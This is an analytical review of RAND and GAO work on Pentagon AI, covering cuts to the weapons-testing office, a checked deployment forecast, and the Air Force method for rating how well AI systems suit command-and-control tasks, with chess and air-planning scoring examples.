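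The order limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. DefenseScoop reported that the office had previously employed 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a higher starting figure of 126 from GAO, but that figure counts authorized civilian positions.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff had taken on more programs than they could handle, some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. The loss of positions is documented, but much of the evidence about its effects comes from the office's own staff, who had reason to oppose the cuts. GAO described a higher risk of undocumented weapon defects but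 did not count actual ones.

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173 in 2025, though GAO noted that several factors contributed. This matters for AI because programs on the list need the director's approval to depart from the AI testing manual. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs in the "middle tier," a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Staff told GAO that the military services might use this route to avoid some tests.

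Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the test office had also removed all its public reports from its website. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that a separate office, which oversees the responsible use of AI, had filled three of its 10 positions by February 2026. DoD has carried out part of S-2 by writing better rules, but it has also cut the staff who oversee operational tests.

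### The deployment forecast

Tarraf and colleagues also estimated when DoD could use the recent advances in AI at scale. Counting from December 2019, they expected some enterprise AI within five years, most mission-support AI in five to ten years, and most operational AI after more than ten. They called this a rough rule of thumb and assumed that DoD would immediately begin investing adequately in all three categories.

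The team expected some individual systems to arrive sooner, for example in electronic warfare or where a capability that sometimes fails would be better than none, so isolated successes do not count for or against the forecast. Nor do older systems such as Patriot and Aegis, which were in service long before 2019, because the forecast concerned new systems based on advances such as deep learning.

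DoD made enterprise AI very widely available in December 2025, a year after the five-year period ended. It opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial generative models to about three million military, civilian and contract personnel. These models are a different technology from the specialized finance and personnel software the team had in mind, and access alone does not show that they improve DoD's work.

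The forecast for mission-support AI looks about right so far. By 2026, within the forecast's five-to-ten-year period, Project Maven had grown into the Maven Smart System, DoD's main command-and-control platform. Its wide adoption goes beyond isolated use, but it does not account for most mission-support AI, and the period has three years left.

It is too early to tell whether RAND's estimate for operational AI was right. DoD's 2026 strategy presented drone swarms and battle-management agents as projects to accelerate, which suggests that they were not yet in routine use across the department. If DoD deploys such systems widely before 2030, the estimate will have been too slow. Early deployment would not by itself refute the team's view of testing, since DoD can field a system before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

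## Matching AI systems to military command tasks

The 2019 report sorted military uses of AI into three broad groups. The 2021 study of command and control (C2) examined the narrower question of whether a particular AI system suits a particular command task. The Air Force found this hard to judge because it takes detailed knowledge of both algorithms and operations, and few of its people had that knowledge of algorithms.

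The Air Force also had a practical reason to ask, because it plans air operations in a 72-hour cycle built on Cold War assumptions. Walsh and colleagues noted that 20 to 40 percent of sorties in the 1991 Gulf War changed between conception and execution. Planners could rework those missions by hand, but the team doubted they could do so against an enemy of similar strength.

The study's method has five steps:

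1. Rate the task on ten problem characteristics, which are features that make a task hard.
2. Rate the AI system on eight solution capabilities.
3. Compare the two sets of ratings to see whether the system has the capabilities the task needs.
4. Choose the measures for judging the system.
5. Build the most promising candidates and test them.

The first three steps are inexpensive and can rule out a poor match before anyone pays to build the system. The comparison has three possible outcomes: the system does not apply, it would apply if developers closed a specific gap, or it applies as it is.

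### How command tasks differ from games

Much of the excitement about AI in the 2010s came from games, so the team rated ten games and game-like test environments alongside ten C2 tasks. Ratings run from 0 (the difficulty is absent) to 4 (it is present to a large extent). For operational tempo, 0 means a response can take weeks and 4 means it must come within seconds. The averages below are calculated from the team's individual ratings.

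| Problem characteristic | What makes a task hard | Games | C2 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo | There is little time to plan and act | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Rate of environment change | Past experience soon goes out of date | 0 | 2.3 |
| Problem complexity | There are many possible situations and actions | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Reducibility | The task does not split into independent parts | 1.1 | 2.1 |
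| Data availability | Data for training and testing are scarce or unrepresentative | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Environmental clutter | Noise or deception obscures the signal | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Stochasticity of action outcomes | Actions have unpredictable effects | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Clarity of goals | It is unclear what counts as a good result | 0 | 1.1 |
| Incompleteness of information | Facts about the situation or the enemy's intentions are missing | 0.9 | 2.6 |
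| Operational risks and benefits | There is much to lose or gain | 0.1 | 2.8 |

The typical game had two or three of these difficulties, while the typical C2 task had nine. The widest gaps were in data and stakes. A chess program can play itself as often as its developers like, but personnel recovery (finding and rescuing isolated people) had no simulator and only dozens of past cases to learn from. Complexity was about equal, because military planners can leave out much of the detail. For example, a planner routing a Tomahawk missile sets waypoints and does not steer it.

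Two team members rated each game, but only one serving or retired officer rated each C2 task, so Walsh and colleagues could not check whether a second officer would have agreed. The choice of games also affects the comparison, because tic-tac-toe and Tetris lower the games' average ratings. Adding up each task's ten ratings gives 15 points for bridge, the hardest game, 14 for Tomahawk planning, the easiest command task, and 27 for nuclear retargeting. Still, the gaps between games and command tasks in data, risk and environmental change are too large for a few different ratings to close.

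### Eight capabilities and an expert panel

The team next needed to know which capabilities matter for which difficulties. It found no agreed answer in the literature, so it ran a Delphi panel, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of one another's answers and then answer again. The 49 participants were AI researchers from federally funded research centers, government laboratories, universities, industry and the military. The team had invited either 50 or 60 people, as the two volumes give different figures.

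For each of the 80 pairings of a characteristic with a capability, the panelists rated from 1 to 9 how important the capability was for a task with that characteristic. They then saw charts of the group's ratings, discussed them online and could revise their own. The team treated a pair as critical if its median rating was above 6.5, and 36 pairs met this test. The last column below, calculated from the team's scoring tables, shows how many of the ten characteristics made each capability critical.

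| Solution capability | Meaning | Critical for |
|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | Time and memory stay manageable as the problem grows | 3 |
| Data efficiency | The system needs few training examples | 4 |
| Soundness | It returns only valid answers | 2 |
| Optimality | It finds the best possible answer | 1 |
| Robustness | It gives reasonable results, or fails gracefully, in unexpected conditions | 9 |
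| Learning | It improves with training or experience | 6 |
| Explainability | An expert can understand why it gave an answer | 4 |
| Assuredness | An expert can determine that it works as intended | 7 |

Optimality came last because many panelists thought it was unattainable in complex or fast-moving situations and meaningless when the goals are vague. Panelists were divided on some other pairs, such as explainability and fast operations. Some argued that a commander needs a quick reason to trust the system, and others that nobody would have time to read an explanation.

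Panelists disagreed on eight pairs after the first round and on only three at the end, according to the team's statistical test. But 25 of the 49 panelists completed the final round, so some of the drop in disagreement may be due to people leaving the panel. Most panelists worked in military settings, which probably helped assuredness and robustness rank so high.

RAND also rated ten AI systems, using source code, published descriptions and interviews with its own AI researchers. The four systems that learn averaged higher than the other six on computational efficiency (3.3 against 1.8), but much lower on data efficiency (0.8 against 3.7), explainability (0.5 against 2.8) and assuredness (0 against 3.3). No system was strong in everything, so choosing any of them meant accepting some weaknesses.

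### Scoring chess programs and air plans

For step three, the team combined the ratings into a suitability score:

score = Σ pᵢ × cⱼ, summed over the 36 critical pairs

Here pᵢ is the task's rating on characteristic i, and cⱼ is the system's rating on capability j. A capability therefore adds the most to the score when the system is good at it and the task depends heavily on it.

Walsh and colleagues illustrated this with chess, which they rated 3 for tempo, 2 for complexity, 3 for reducibility and 0 for everything else. They compared AlphaZero, a self-taught program, with alpha-beta pruning, an older search method that stops examining a move once it is clearly worse than one already found.

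| Capability | Chess ratings that call for it | Alpha-beta pruning | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Data efficiency | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Soundness | 3 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Optimality | 0 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0 × 3 = 0 |
| Robustness | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 0 = 0 |
| Learning | 2 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Explainability | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
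| Assuredness | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 8 × 0 = 0 |
| **Total** | | **85** | **33** |

AlphaZero scores far lower even though it is the stronger player. Its advantage is in optimality, which counts only when the stakes are high, and the team had rated the stakes in chess at 0. Raising that rating to 4 widens the gap, to 149 versus 61, because explainability and assuredness also matter when the stakes are high. The team replied that its method is meant for real-world tasks, where those qualities matter more than in a game. That is reasonable, but the score then measures how well a system fits what the experts wanted rather than how well it will perform.

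The team's military example was the master air attack plan, the daily schedule that assigns aircraft to missions. The candidates were a mixed-integer program, an exact optimizer that searches for the best possible schedule, and a greedy heuristic, a simple rule that schedules the most important missions first until the aircraft run out. The heuristic scored 199 and the optimizer 176. Compared with the optimizer, the heuristic scored 24 points higher for speed and 8 higher for explainability, but 9 lower for optimality.

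This lead partly reflects how the team rated speed. On its scale, a method rates 1 if its computing time grows polynomially with the problem's size and 2 if it grows linearly. Walsh and colleagues described the optimizer as polynomial and the heuristic as linear or better, yet rated them 0 and 4. With ratings of 1 and 2, the heuristic's lead would shrink from 23 points to 5. The optimizer's 0 is defensible because such methods can take exponentially longer in the worst case, but the heuristic's 4 is harder to justify.

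A more basic problem is that strengths can make up for a fatal weakness in the total score. Suppose the heuristic often produced impossible schedules and so rated 0 for soundness. It would lose only 20 points and, at 179, would still score higher than the optimizer. The score alone would not rule out such a system, though early screening or the tests in step five should.

The team acknowledged that its ratings relied on judgment, that it had weighted all critical pairs equally, and that a task's characteristics can vary with the situation. Small differences between scores mean little, and the method is most useful as a checklist that requires people to state their assumptions.

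### Three case studies of hybrid systems

The study's main conclusion about design, based on three case studies, was that command and control (C2) often needs hybrid systems, which combine methods with different strengths.

The first tested the two air-planning methods, a heuristic and an optimizer, on a problem with 20 aircraft of five types, four tankers, eight bases and 50 possible missions in 24 hours. The heuristic took two seconds to find a plan within 17 percent of the best possible value. The optimizer needed about ten minutes to find a better plan and ten hours to come within 2 percent. Each tanker flight in the optimizer's plan refueled 7.5 missions on average, compared with 2.6 in the heuristic's. Drawing a mission's aircraft from several bases might be a problem if communications were poor. When the team added a penalty for this, the optimizer cut the average number of bases per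 mission from 1.9 to 1.4 without losing any mission value.

The obvious way to combine the heuristic and the optimizer, neither of which uses machine learning, is to give the optimizer the heuristic's plan as a starting point. Planners would have a usable plan within seconds and could let the computer improve it for as long as time allowed. The team gave this hybrid a score of 200, only one point above the heuristic alone. The measured times support it much better than the score does, although they come from separate runs of the two methods, not from a trial of the combination.

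The second case study was about target recognition. The team modified the strategy game StarCraft II so that an aircraft had to identify units on the ground with a sensor that became less reliable with distance and was right only half the time at long range. A reinforcement-learning agent had to learn where to fly. In the hybrid version, an expert system predicted what the sensor would report after each possible move and recommended to the agent the move likely to remove the most uncertainty.

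Uncertainty here means entropy, a standard measure from information theory. In an invented example, a vehicle is equally likely to be a tank or a truck, so the uncertainty is one bit. If flying closer would make the sensor 90 percent accurate, the next reading would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so the move is worth about 0.53 bits. A move that left the sensor at 50 percent accuracy would be worth nothing.

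Only the hybrid was robust to sensor noise. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the expert system relied on sensor error rates that were known in advance for each condition. If an enemy used new camouflage, those rates would be wrong. The simulated noise also depended only on distance, whereas weather, jamming and decoys also affect real sensors.

The third case study concerned personnel recovery, which involved too many possible situations for people to work through unaided and too few past cases or simulations to train a machine. In the team's solution, people supplied their knowledge of the problem and a computer used Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities as evidence arrived. Walsh and colleagues judged this combination more suitable than people or AI alone.

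Together, the cases make it plausible that combining methods helps, but "hybrid" refers to two planning algorithms in one case, a learning agent with an expert adviser in another, and a person with a computer in the third. The term is so broad that almost any practical system would qualify. The more useful lesson is to find out what a method lacks and add a component that supplies it.

### Performance, effectiveness and suitability

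A good match on paper still has to prove itself, so the team divided the measures for step four into three kinds. For software that writes an air attack plan, they might look like this:

- **Performance** is whether the software does what its designers intended. An example is the time it takes to produce a plan.
- **Effectiveness** is whether it improves the military result, for instance by increasing the percentage of targets destroyed.
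- **Suitability** is whether the Air Force can deploy and support it. One test is whether it works with the other software in an air operations center.

Effectiveness is the hardest of these to measure, because a mission's outcome depends on things like the weather and enemy mistakes as well as the quality of the plan. The team therefore advised against judging decisions by mission outcomes alone, and suggested also using simulations to check whether a decision would have worked under other conditions.

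The team collected 241 metrics from 30 AI-related funding announcements that DARPA issued between 2014 and 2020 to see what developers measured in practice. Most were measures of performance. Of the programs, 53 percent had a metric for optimality and 50 percent had one for soundness, the two capabilities that the expert panel ranked lowest. Only a third had one for robustness, which the panel ranked highest.

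Walsh and colleagues offered two explanations for the finding. Academic researchers traditionally compare systems by accuracy, and developers usually show that a system works in limited conditions before they test it more widely. The second explanation makes the finding less damning, since DARPA funds early research and other offices may test for effectiveness later. The metrics were also difficult to classify, and two team members who sorted them separately disagreed widely before settling on one list.

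The team recommended that the Air Force develop metrics for robustness and explainability, build test environments that resemble C2 tasks more closely than games do, and invest in robustness and assuredness. It suggested that the Air Force meanwhile start with C2 tasks that have fewer difficulties, or use AI only for suitable parts of a larger task.

### Scarce data and language models

Other research supports the study's concern about data. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, an earlier RAND study of AI-assisted mission planning, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) found simulators crucial where data are scarce. But a fast simulator may be too crude for its lessons to apply in the real world, and an accurate one needs more computing power. They also warned that the choice of reward can change an AI system's behavior in unexpected ways. At TNO, a Dutch research organization, Heslinga,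 Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) still listed scarce historical and threat data among the obstacles to using AI for military tasks, including mission planning. They considered simulated data a promising alternative.

The 2021 ratings are most out of date on language models, because the ten systems rated included none. A current language model needs no separate training for each task, so it would probably rate higher for data efficiency than the learning systems of 2020. That advantage would matter most for tasks such as personnel recovery. A language model can also give reasons for its plan, but these may not reflect how it arrived at the plan, so a higher rating for explainability would be harder to justify.

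Soundness and assuredness are also difficult to achieve. A well-written air plan may still assign the same aircraft to two missions at once. One remedy is a hybrid of the kind the study favored, in which a language model turns the commander's guidance into a formal scheduling problem and an optimizer solves it. The optimizer guarantees that the schedule obeys the constraints in that problem, but the model may misinterpret the guidance or omit a constraint, so someone still has to check the problem against the guidance.

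An undated article published by CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank, argued that the language models of its time were not good enough to help planners make sense of a military situation. This may not be true of newer models. Much like RAND, the article advised military professionals to tailor their problems to what the tools can and cannot do.
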